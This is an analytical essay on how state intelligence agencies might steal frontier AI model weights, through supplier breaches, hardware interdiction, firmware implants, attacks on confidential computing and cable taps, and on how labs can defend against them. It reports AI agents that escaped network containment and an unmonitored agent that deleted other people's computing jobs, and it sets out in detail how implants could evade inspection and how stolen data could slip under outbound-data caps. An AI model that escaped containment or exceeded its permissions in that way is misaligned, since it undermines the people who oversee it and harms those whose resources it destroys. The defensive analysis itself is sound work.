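In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's models through a supplier. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. According to rud.is, they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that the contractors had reached neither weights nor customer data.

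The 90 minutes are a good sign, but the two weeks are a better guide to how the lab would fare against spies. The contractors were not professionals hiding from a counter-intelligence team, and they still had access for that long before Anthropic knew. Being able to use a model also gives someone much less than having its weights. The case mainly shows that people with partial access, at a little-known company, can get further than the lab intended.

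Two further failures in Anthropic's August report involved no attacker. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback ran without the filters meant to block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, and nobody noticed the gap for eleven months. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

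In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring of AI use did not cover the employee or the agents that the first agent started. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

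These were failures of safety controls, and the logging around the weights may be much better. Both still suggest that a spy could be hard to catch. The agent drew attention by destroying something, but an intruder who only reads data has good reason to change nothing. One control stayed off for eleven months when nobody was trying to hide it, so a skilled agency might be able to keep a small gap open for longer.

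In 2026, labs' own AI agents also got past the network boundaries meant to contain them, in some cases because a test environment was set up incorrectly (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The absence of a known state theft is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and the most capable frontier models are newer than that. A thief who released stolen weights or sold access to them would probably reveal the theft, but an agency that took weights only to study them would not release them or sell access.

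Anthropic expects the problem to get worse for three reasons. It is renting computing power from more providers, some less careful than others, which gives attackers more places to attack. Attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. And as the company makes it harder to learn from a model by querying it, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. This last reason applies mainly to rivals and foreign states, and less to an agency that can ask for access.

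### When the attacker is the lab's own government

Nearly everything above assumes a foreign attacker. RAND warns that labs are harder to defend in countries where intelligence services operate domestically, but it doesn't name those countries or quantify the difficulty.

Its list of attack methods includes, under human intelligence, pressure on the organisation itself and access that the organisation approves. It also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. A foreign service can attempt some of these only at enormous risk, while a home government has police, courts and regulators. Controls against disloyal employees are also much weaker if the company's own management orders the access, because a rule that two people must approve a request doesn't stop them from approving one from the chief executive.

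RAND's scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. A home agency could be more or less willing than a foreign one, because it risks less from an arrest or a diplomatic crisis but may have more to lose from a court case or a scandal. RAND did not ask its experts which effect is larger, so its scores cannot be used to tell.

Anthropic's published threat model puts advanced state attackers out of scope, without distinguishing between the Chinese and American governments. So Anthropic makes no promise to keep its weights from the NSA, but it hasn't singled the NSA out as a threat either. Anthropic's policy also recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Safeguards that strong would make it harder for a government to get weights by quietly pressuring one person at the top, but Anthropic's current protections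 fall well short of them.

The measures that would help labs most against China may also give American agencies information about the labs' defences. Rosen wants the American government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Thiergart has proposed that the intelligence community run practice attacks on labs' defences. Both ideas make sense if the threat is foreign, and a lab at SL3 would probably gain a great deal from either. But a practice attack by the NSA would also show the NSA where the lab is weak. A lab could limit this by insisting that it alone keeps the findings, or by hiring private testers, though they would know less than the agency about what an OC5 attacker can do, and that knowledge is the reason to ask the agency.

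## Could an agency tamper with a lab's hardware before delivery?

The NSA has altered network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, so a Five Eyes agency could probably get an altered server into a lab's order. Exploiting it would be harder than in the best documented case, which involved a Syrian telephone company. The server would have to end up somewhere useful in a very large cluster, and the lab would have to fail to notice the alteration.

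### What the NSA did to shipped equipment

The main evidence is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a short article that the head of the NSA's Access and Target Development team wrote for an internal newsletter. Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who received Snowden's files, published it with his book *No Place to Hide* in 2014, and Der Spiegel published a less redacted copy in 2015. According to the article, the NSA and its partners intercept servers or routers being shipped to a target and divert them to a secret location. Staff from Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit that Joyce later led, install a "beacon", an implant that later contacts the agency's covert infrastructure. They then repack the equipment and send it on to the buyer.

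The article's example is the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which had ordered equipment for its internet backbone. One of the beacons made contact after several months. NSA analysts surveyed the network and found that the backbone also carried Syria's mobile phone traffic. The agency, which had never broken into that mobile network before, could now automatically copy billing records showing who called whom and from where. It went on to reach other mobile networks in the region.

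The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a 2019 survey of the Snowden files on supply chains, describes a second case. The NSA intercepted hardware overseas that had been ordered from a Chinese manufacturer for a network carrying classified phone calls, and put beacons in the hardware. According to a 2013 slide, the agency had worked out in detail how the target bought its hardware and expected this knowledge to create further opportunities.

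Both are success stories that insiders told to colleagues, but they include specific results, which makes them better evidence than a catalogue entry. The newsletter's author counted such operations among the unit's most productive. According to a 2007 presentation, the NSA used them against "isolated or complex networks". A lab that cuts its most sensitive systems off from the internet, as SL5 would require, closes off easier routes and so gives an agency more reason to consider tampering with its hardware before delivery.

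The known targets were all foreign. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* summarises Greenwald's account, in which the NSA intercepted equipment leaving the United States for customers abroad. The agency could also work closer to the factories. *Core Secrets* (Maass and Poitras, 2014) cites leaked documents that place NSA field staff in China, Germany and South Korea, under a programme that included "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling" work. All three countries make a lot of telecommunications equipment, but the documents don't specify what the staff did there.

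### How Cisco responded

The newsletter's photographs reportedly showed routers made by Cisco, an American company. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama in May 2014 to ask for limits on what the agencies could do. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). Mark Chandler, Cisco's head of legal affairs, argued that the company obeyed American export law and should be able to rely on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries, according to SecurityWeek.

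Cisco also began sending equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. Its security chief, John Stewart, said in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) that an agency that didn't know where a router was going would "have to target all of them". Some customers picked up their hardware from the distributor themselves.

Stewart said in CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* that Cisco still has no control over a box after handing it to DHL or FedEx, although he thought the risk was low for most customers. Cisco had also searched its own routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart admitted that the company didn't know what the NSA's would look like.

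### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek claimed that Chinese military operatives had put tiny malicious chips on motherboards being made in China for Supermicro, an American server company. The alleged victims included Apple, Amazon and more than two dozen other American companies.

The alleged operation involved altering boards at the factory, whereas the NSA intercepted shipments. Interception requires finding the right box, but only the target receives altered equipment. A factory attack avoids that search, but many customers receive the altered boards and any of them might notice. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that a factory attack was plausible but very risky for the attacker, who had safer alternatives.

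Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story. MacRumors' *Department of Homeland Security Has 'No Reason to Doubt' Apple's Denial* (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had "no reason to doubt" the companies. SecurityWeek reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same position. That wording is weaker than a finding that nothing had happened. But a company Supermicro hired to audit its products found no malicious chips, and two of Bloomberg's named sources publicly doubted the story's conclusions.

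Bloomberg stood by the story, citing 17 sources and more than 100 interviews. Schneier (2018) made the best argument against it in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*. If somebody had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, he argued, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He also thought there were easier and less obvious ways to backdoor such equipment. His argument seems right, and the story shouldn't count as evidence of large-scale tampering. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the story more harshly, still said that the attack it described "would have worked".

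### Trackers in AI servers

The closest modern parallel involves AI hardware. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers diverting them to China (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic described it to Reuters, and five others in the AI server business said they knew about it. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro (the company in Bloomberg's story) containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

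The trackers were usually in the packaging, but one 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. The sources didn't know who had installed them or where along the route. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it didn't install secret trackers in its products. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China*, thought it as likely as not that the manufacturers didn't know about the trackers.

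If the report is accurate, the US government can get physical access to AI servers between the factory and the buyer and open them when it wants to, which is most of what the delivery side of an interdiction operation needs. But a tracker only reports a shipment's location. It doesn't need to work with the server's electronics, survive installation or read any data, so the case is no evidence that anyone can get information out of an AI server this way.

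The agencies involved were probably the Commerce Department, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI, which were enforcing export law against suspected smugglers. American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers, so a buyer who looks can find them. Those resellers may have had more reason to look than a lab would.

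### From one shipment to a whole cluster

In the Syrian operation, the NSA already knew what the order was for. A frontier lab may run its models on tens of thousands of servers, which arrive over months. Some features of such a cluster would help an agency tamper with the hardware.

- **Few suppliers.** A small number of companies assemble most AI servers around chips from Nvidia and AMD. An agency that learned how one of these companies builds, stores and ships its machines could use the knowledge against several labs.
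- **Known addresses.** Large AI data centres are too big to hide, and Cisco's trick with unrelated addresses would be hard to copy for thousands of servers that must all reach one building. For a single replacement part, it could still work.
- **Urgent schedules.** Idle chips are expensive, so a lab wants new machines running within days. That leaves little time for inspection, and in a busy supply chain a truck that arrives a day late may not seem suspicious.

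A lab that rents a cloud company's machines, as Anthropic increasingly does, may never see the hardware arrive, so it depends on the cloud company's checks for tampering.

Assigning servers to positions at random makes tampering less likely to succeed. Suppose that a cluster has 20,000 servers and that an implant is useful in only 200 of the positions. An agency that alters five servers has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least one into a useful position, and it would have to alter 69 for an even chance. The protection is weaker than this example suggests because the machines that manage storage or outgoing traffic are often separate models on separate orders, so an agency could pick them out. Any server that runs a model also holds at least part of its weights, so an implant in an ordinary machine might still be near valuable data.

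Labs also install the same approved copy of the operating system and programs on each new machine. This erases anything an agency added to the disk, but not an implant in the firmware, which the next section covers.

A lab that buys thousands of identical servers can also compare them with each other to look for tampering. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had quoted and who doubted its story, told The Intercept that fully verifying a server requires destructive testing against a known good reference, and that defining such a reference is "difficult to impossible". The lab's other servers are an imperfect substitute, since a server that an agency altered in transit should differ from them in some way, such as its weight, its power use or the contents of a firmware chip. The comparison fails if somebody altered every unit at the factory.

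Finally, a lab can use attestation, a cryptographic check that a machine is running the code it should be. Attestation is probably the best of these defences because a lab can run it automatically on every server. But it checks code, and an agency with physical access to the server can also change the hardware.

### Why physical access matters for confidential computing

Confidential computing, the in-memory encryption that RAND recommended to labs, is supposed to protect data even from people who control the machine. The processor runs the sensitive work in a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It also signs attestations with a secret key, so a remote user can check what is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell versions of confidential computing.

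In 2025 researchers published attacks that used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacks exploit the same weakness. The processor encrypts data using a key and the data's address in memory, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker can therefore see when a value repeats at an address without being able to decrypt it.

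The TEE.fail attack records this encrypted traffic and uses repetitions in it to work out secrets. Another attack, Battering RAM, makes several memory addresses lead to one physical location and extracts secrets through the overlap. Battering RAM worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

The most serious result for a lab is that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy (The Hacker News, 2025). Nvidia's protection for its AI chips depends on the processor's TEE, so a stolen key can make an unprotected AI workload pass a customer's attestation check.

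The TEE.fail interposer cost under $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. An OC5 agency could afford either, so the lower price mainly helps weaker attackers, such as a dishonest data centre employee.

Neither of the main processor makers promised a fix. Intel (2025) said the research didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. This is defensible for a chip company, since someone with physical access to a server can attack it in many ways. But it leaves the lab, or the company whose data centre it rents, responsible for keeping attackers away from the machines.

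*TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Intel once sold a consumer version of its technology that resisted such attacks by varying the encryption on every write, but discontinued it partly because it was slow. The Hacker News reported that software countermeasures are possible but likely to be expensive, and that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

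It is less clear how much these attacks would help an agency that only handles a server in transit. TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, according to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A lab would install its own operating system on delivery, so an agency that left an interposer in the machine would also need a way into the running system. The attack better suits someone who can enter the data centre later, such as a technician or the building's operator. Interdiction adds to the risk mainly because that person might then not have to install the device.

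### The odds of finding an implant

A lab can't inspect every server thoroughly, so it has to decide how many to check. Suppose that an agency has altered *k* servers in a large delivery. The lab picks a fraction *f* of the delivery at random, and each inspection of an altered server finds the implant with probability *q*. Any one altered server then has a probability *fq* of discovery and 1 − *fq* of escaping. If the inspections are independent, all of the altered servers escape with probability (1 − *fq*)^*k*, so the chance that the lab finds at least one is:

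1 − (1 − *fq*)^*k*

| Altered servers (*k*) | Share inspected (*f*) | Chance that an inspection finds the implant (*q*) | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 100% | 23% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 97% |
| 69 | 5% | 50% | 83% |

The last row shows the agency from the random placement example, which had to alter 69 servers for an even chance of reaching a useful position. Random placement makes random inspection more effective, because the agency must alter more machines and the lab has more chances to find one.

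Only the product *fq* matters in the formula, so a weak check on every server can be more likely to find tampering than a thorough check on a few. A lab with 20,000 servers might use FitzPatrick's destructive testing on 20 of them, or 0.1 percent. If five servers had been altered, this would find at least one of them about 0.5 percent of the time, even if the test never missed an implant. A quick automated comparison of all 20,000 that caught each implant only one time in ten would find at least one about 41 percent of the time.

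However, the formula overstates the lab's chances if all the implants are of the same kind. Suppose that *q* is 50 percent because there is an even chance that the lab's method can detect this kind of implant at all. If it can't, the lab will miss every one. Inspecting half the servers then gives about a 48 percent chance of a find instead of 76 percent, and inspecting all of them can't raise the chance above 50 percent. This seems closer to the real situation, since Cisco didn't know what to look for. American intelligence agencies had the same problem, and admitted in a classified 2009 report that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply chain tampering reliably.

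A lab should therefore use several kinds of check that fail for different reasons, such as reading firmware, weighing parts and taking X-rays, before paying for more of one kind. It should choose a random sample of machines to open after delivery, so that nobody in the supply chain knows which ones it will pick. It should also inspect all of the few machines that control storage and outgoing data, because a single implant there would do the most damage and random sampling would probably miss it.

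A lab that found one implant could take it apart, search the rest of its cluster and warn the supplier's other customers, which might include the agency's foreign targets. Suppose the lab inspected 5 percent of the servers delivered to it, using a method that detected implants half the time. An agency that accepted at most a 5 percent risk of discovery could then alter only two servers. The agency also wouldn't know the lab's actual inspection and detection rates, so even modest inspections could deter a cautious agency if it believed they were happening.

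That caution should be greatest when the target is a domestic lab, because the supplier, the lab and probably the cloud company are all domestic businesses that could complain as Cisco did. An agency that still wanted to tamper with hardware would have good reason to choose one or two machines carefully, or to look for a supplier willing to help. The Snowden files describe an NSA programme, SENTRY OWL, that worked with foreign companies to make their products "exploitable for SIGINT", meaning open to the agency's spying. With a supplier's help, an agency doesn't have to intercept deliveries, and if the supplier altered every unit the same way, comparing the servers wouldn't reveal it.

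## Could firmware implants survive a lab's defences and get the weights out?

An implant in firmware would probably survive a lab's routine reinstalls, and it could stay hidden for years in a component that nobody checks. To steal the model weights, it would still have to send a terabyte or more past the lab's limits on outgoing data. Encryption keys, code or research notes would be much easier to steal.

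### Why firmware outlives a reinstall

Firmware is the built-in code that controls a device's basic functions. When a lab reinstalls a server, it overwrites the operating system on the disk but not the firmware, which is stored on the motherboard and in parts such as the network card. Motherboard firmware runs before the operating system and loads it, so an implant there can tamper with a newly installed system before any security software starts.

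The NSA's leaked catalogue (2013) includes several firmware implants. HALLUXWATER, for Huawei firewalls, survived upgrades to the operating system and the start-up code, and is listed as already deployed. *DEITYBOUNCE* (Schneier, 2014) reprints the entry for an implant that sat in the firmware of Dell servers and ran code while Windows loaded. The NSA also offered IRONCHEF, which let an operator find out why the agency's spyware had been removed from a target and then reinstall it.

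Kaspersky (2015) described the Equation Group, a hacking team whose tools included two modules for reprogramming hard drive firmware. ITPro's *Kaspersky uncovers hard drive hackers with Stuxnet links* reports that the altered firmware could keep a hidden storage area that survived reformatting and reinstallation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* gives a figure of about 500 infected systems in at least 42 countries. Kaspersky found the hard drive modules on only a few of these systems and thought the group probably saved them for its most valuable targets.

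The Equation Group was probably the NSA, but the public evidence is indirect. The EFF points to similarities with other malware that researchers have linked to Western agencies, and to an anonymous former NSA employee who told Reuters that the agency wrote the code. The catalogue also lists IRATEMONK, a hard-drive firmware implant, which class slides from Boston University match to one of the Equation Group's programs.

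The hard-drive module is rare, but a frontier lab would presumably be valuable enough to target with it. The difficulty of making such a module is more reassuring. Costin Raiu, a Kaspersky researcher, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* that it required the drive makers' source code, and it wasn't clear how the NSA could have got that. An agency would have to do similar work for each new accelerator or network card.

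### Where an implant could sit in an AI server

An AI server contains several small computers besides the main one, and each runs its own firmware. The leaks predate today's AI clusters, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from what each part does.

| Part | Its job | What an implant there might reach | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Lets administrators monitor, restart and reinstall the server from a distance, even when the operating system is off | Control of the server, plus a network connection of its own | A separate, restricted management network |
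| Network card | Carries the server's traffic | Data on its way in or out | Encryption of the data before it reaches the card |
| AI accelerator | Does the model's calculations | Unencrypted weights | Checks on the accelerator's firmware |
| Storage drive | Holds saved weights and other files | Stored files, and space to hide copies | Encryption, if the keys are somewhere else |

RAND's benchmarks call for encrypting stored weights even at the lowest security level. The Equation Group's technique of infecting drive firmware would therefore be a poor way to steal a model, because most of the data on the drive would be encrypted. The accelerator is a better place for an implant, because the weights have to be readable there while the chip uses them.

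A management controller is probably easier to break into than an accelerator. Whether breaking into one gives an attacker the weights depends on whether the accelerator can block access from the rest of the server. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), requires accelerators to block that access themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement, because their memory isolation depends on the main processor's trusted execution environment, which the TEE.fail attack targeted.

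### Flaws in management controllers

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management controller software, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. It has the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025). In June the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that it was the first management controller flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* shows that federal agencies had three weeks to fix the problem or stop using the product.

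According to Eclypsium, the affected software runs in servers from several large makers, including Gigabyte and Supermicro. Eclypsium sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but CISA's listing is independent evidence that somebody had exploited this one. The listing doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, so it isn't evidence that a state was involved.

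RAND had already cited a 2023 report of firmware flaws, discovered after a breach at Gigabyte, that endangered millions of data centre servers. It also cited an earlier RAND study of zero-days, which found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it. If flaws in management controllers stay hidden for anything like that long, an agency could have known about one like the MegaRAC flaw long before Eclypsium did.

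A well-run lab should keep its management controllers on a network that only a few administrators can reach, so an attacker on the internet would have to get onto that network before using these flaws. They are more useful to an agency that already has a foothold, perhaps through an administrator's laptop, and wants to keep it. Censys warns that ordinary network controls offer little protection once an attacker holds the controller, because the controller runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources.

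### What each defence would catch

A hardware root of trust is a small protected part of a chip that checks the first code to run, using a key or fingerprint from the factory. If an intruder rewrote the firmware it guards, the check would fail and the lab would find out. But the lab has to trust that the chip left the factory unaltered. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. A root of trust also covers only some parts, so a server with a well-protected processor may still contain an unprotected drive.

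In measured boot, each stage of start-up computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next stage before running it, and stores the fingerprint where later software can't change it. This can expose firmware that has a valid signature but is the wrong version, such as an old one with a known flaw. But the lab has to compare the fingerprints against a list of correct ones, which it normally gets from the maker. If the maker had shipped altered firmware to everyone, the list would include the altered firmware's fingerprint. Measured boot also misses an implant that enters through a flaw after start-up and stays in memory, although a restart should remove it.

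Attestation lets a different machine check that record, so the lab can refuse to send weights or decryption keys to any server whose firmware fails the check. An outside check matters because an infected part can't be trusted to report on itself. Kaspersky explained that the commands for checking a hard drive's firmware run through that same firmware, so an altered drive can hide the change. Its researcher Vitaly Kamluk told Threatpost that finding the implant meant removing the drive and giving it to one of very few experts in the world.

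Attestation depends on each chip's signing key staying secret, and TEE.fail broke that assumption. It also depends on the maker giving keys only to genuine chips. If the maker gave a key to an agency, the agency's own device could pass the check.

A device that requires signed updates accepts only firmware with the maker's digital signature. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject anything else even when the intruder fully controls the server, since someone who can alter the firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. This would stop an intruder who had only administrator rights, but not one who had stolen the signing key. RAND reports that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. It thinks that probably only very well-resourced attackers could get secrets like the firmware-signing keys of Intel or Cisco, and the NSA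 is such an attacker.

Frequent reimaging means wiping servers on a schedule and reinstalling them from a clean copy. It removes ordinary malware and any spyware that a firmware implant has placed in the operating system. The implant then has to reinstall the spyware each time, which gives the lab's monitoring another chance to detect it. IRONCHEF was meant for this situation, so the NSA had evidently planned for targets that cleaned their machines. The lab still has to trust the manufacturer's firmware, and replacing a suspect part is more reliable. Kaspersky thought it easier and cheaper to throw away a suspect drive than to repair it, but a lab would hesitate to throw away a rack of accelerators.

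All five defences depend on the maker, and most companies that design AI chips are American. RAND notes that governments may legally compel suppliers to help or reach secret agreements with them. There is no sign that suppliers helped the NSA build the implants in its catalogue, and SecurityWeek pointed out that Der Spiegel's report didn't allege it. Still, a lab worried about its own government can't treat the maker's signature as independent evidence that firmware is safe. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the same kind of dependence for links between sites by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw or backdoor in one isn't enough to expose the data. A lab can't do that with accelerators, because data has to be readable on whichever chip processes it.

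### Moving a terabyte past the monitoring

Suppose an agency has an implant that can read the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time the agency would need to send the weights out.

| What the agency takes | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
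|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days | 25 years |
| A large body of code | 100 MB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| One design note | 50 kB | Under a hundredth of a second | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |

An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, pushes a thief towards the slower transfers on the right of the table. A five-terabyte model would take five times as long as a one-terabyte model, while storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time but lose some quality. The thief also can't use the whole allowance without crowding out the lab's own traffic. An implant that used a tenth of a 1 Mbit/s cap to avoid attention would need about two and a half years to send one terabyte, and by then the lab would probably have much better models.

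The bandwidth cap works even if nobody notices the implant, and Thiergart and colleagues rely on it for this reason. Their SL5 design puts the machines that handle weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network in a single building, and limits how much data can physically leave it. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its own bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't tell which column of the table applies.

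A cap on outbound data has to cover every route out, because a strict limit on the main connection achieves little if management controllers have their own route to the internet. RAND's advice to enforce the cap in hardware also matters here, because the NSA's catalogue included firmware implants for firewalls, which sit at the boundary where the cap applies.

The SL5 design requires staff to use encrypted drives for any transfer above the limit. An agency that copied one of those drives would then need only the key, which is a few dozen bytes and could be sent under any cap in the table in a fraction of a second. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, such as electromagnetic emissions or power use. Many experts consider them far too slow for a full set of weights, but an attacker could use them to steal a key that unlocks the weights.

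Cutting a network off from the internet makes it harder for an implant to send anything out, but the separation is rarely perfect. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 malware families, all suspected to be the work of states, that had crossed into or out of isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to be isolated, had about 300 unintended connections a year.

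### Why RAND's experts disagree about egress limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" about capping the output of systems that can access weights. Some experts thought a cap was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

The split probably exists because labs keep weights in very different kinds of system. If a lab's public service produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, its legitimate output is 32 Mbit/s, and the cap has to be at least that high. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte in about 69 hours, and one who used 1 percent of it would need about 290 days. A cap on such a service would slow a careful thief but might not stop one. A storage system that almost never needs to send weights could be capped at 10 kbit/s without disrupting normal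 use.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. They suggest keeping outputs small by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by sending out summaries of results. They haven't settled on a figure for the cap. Their isolated network is only for development and internal use, so an agency might prefer to attack the copies of the model that serve customers.

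The cap causes the most difficulty for labs that train one model across several sites, because those sites have to exchange very large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may be infeasible under their rules, which a lab racing its competitors would find hard to accept. For stored weights, and for models in internal use with modest output, the arithmetic supports a cap.

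### If the agency wants to watch or to sabotage

Firmware persistence is more useful to an agency that wants to read a lab's research for years than to one that only wants the weights, because the agency can keep its access after getting in once. For long-term spying, the servers that hold code and internal messages would be more useful than the ones that hold weights, and a lab probably guards them less strictly. Even at 10 kbit/s, an implant could send a thousand design notes of the size in the table in about 11 hours, or spread the transfer over months.

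The lab's better defence is to restrict which outside addresses each server can contact, and to look for small, regular connections that have no business purpose. An implant that reports for years gives the lab many chances to notice these connections. The agency would also need a new implant whenever the lab replaced the machine.

Sabotage requires almost no outgoing data, so an egress limit would not prevent it. Crude sabotage, such as disabling servers, is fairly easy for someone who controls their management controllers. The official record of the MegaRAC flaw links to press coverage describing it as a bug that lets hackers "brick" servers, or permanently disable them. The lab would lose time and equipment but keep its models if it had backups elsewhere.

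Changing a model quietly through firmware would be difficult, because firmware handles raw numbers and an agency would have to know which of a trillion to alter. A lab can detect even a single changed number in a finished model by comparing the stored weights with a saved fingerprint. That check doesn't work during training, when the weights change constantly. An implant that introduced small errors during training could slow a lab's progress without causing an obvious failure, and engineers might blame a faulty chip. Repeating a sample of the calculations on other machines would expose the implant, unless those machines all had it too.

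## What would access to internet cables and data-centre links give an agency?

An agency that taps a cable copies data the lab is sending anyway, so it doesn't have to get what it steals past the lab's limits on outgoing data, as an implant inside the lab would. The Five Eyes agencies tapped cables on a very large scale, including the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Companies now encrypt most of this traffic, so a tap mainly shows who is communicating and how much. But in December 2026 US officials warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, and an agency able to exploit them could read more.

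### The taps in the leaks

The Guardian reported in June 2013 that GCHQ had attached probes to transatlantic fibre-optic cables where they come ashore in Britain. The system, called Tempora, stored the content of communications for three days and the metadata (such as who contacted whom, and when) for thirty, so analysts could look back at traffic from before they took an interest in a person. By 2012 GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables and could process at least 46 at a time. Some of the companies that ran the cables had secretly agreed to help.

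GCHQ couldn't keep everything, so it first discarded bulky traffic of little value, such as peer-to-peer downloads, which cut the volume by about 30 percent. It then searched the rest for about 71,000 "selectors", such as phone numbers and email addresses, 31,000 of them chosen by the NSA. A system like this might well discard a terabyte of encrypted model weights unless someone had set it to watch the relevant addresses.

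The NSA ran similar collection inside the United States with help from telecommunications companies. In 2015 the New York Times and ProPublica identified AT&T as the partner in a programme called FAIRVIEW. They reported that AT&T had put surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its US internet hubs, and that the NSA had praised its "extreme willingness to help" in a document. The law can also compel some of this help, so a lab's traffic may pass through a company that cannot refuse to assist.

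### MUSCULAR

MUSCULAR, a joint NSA and GCHQ programme that The Washington Post revealed in October 2013, is the case that most resembles a modern lab's situation. Google encrypted its users' connections, but both Google and Yahoo sent data between their own data centres unencrypted, over private fibre. The NSA and GCHQ copied that traffic outside the United States, using secret access from a telecommunications provider not named in the Post's documents. A sketch on an NSA slide showed that Google added and removed the encryption where the public internet met its cloud.

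In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the NSA's collectors sent 181,280,466 new records back to headquarters, or about six million a day. They included metadata as well as text, audio and video. The agencies had to build tools to unpack the companies' private data formats, and analysts complained that bulk transfers of Yahoo mailboxes were overwhelming them. An agency collecting a lab's internal traffic would probably face both problems.

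The Post reported that collection on this scale would have been illegal inside the United States. Abroad, it reported, the NSA worked mostly outside the surveillance court's supervision, under a presidential order on intelligence called Executive Order 12333, and could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. The NSA denied using the order to get around American surveillance law. Because the rules differ by location, an American lab that links data centres in several countries might have less legal protection on some stretches of its fibre than on others.

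Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged". Yahoo said it had not given any government access to its data centres. Google had already sped up its plans to encrypt the links between its data centres, Yahoo finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft announced similar plans.

### What encryption changed

Two computers setting up an encrypted connection usually start with a key exchange, in which they agree on a secret key over an open line. They then scramble the data with that key. Someone who records the whole connection gets the public part of the exchange and the scrambled data, but would have to solve a mathematical problem thought to be infeasible to work out the key. So to read the data, an agency with a tap now also needs the key, control of a machine at one end, or a way to break the cryptography.

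Stealing a server's long-term key is less useful than it once was. Modern connections mostly use forward secrecy, in which both sides make a fresh secret for each connection and then delete it. An agency with the long-term key could impersonate the server from then on, but it couldn't decrypt traffic it had already recorded.

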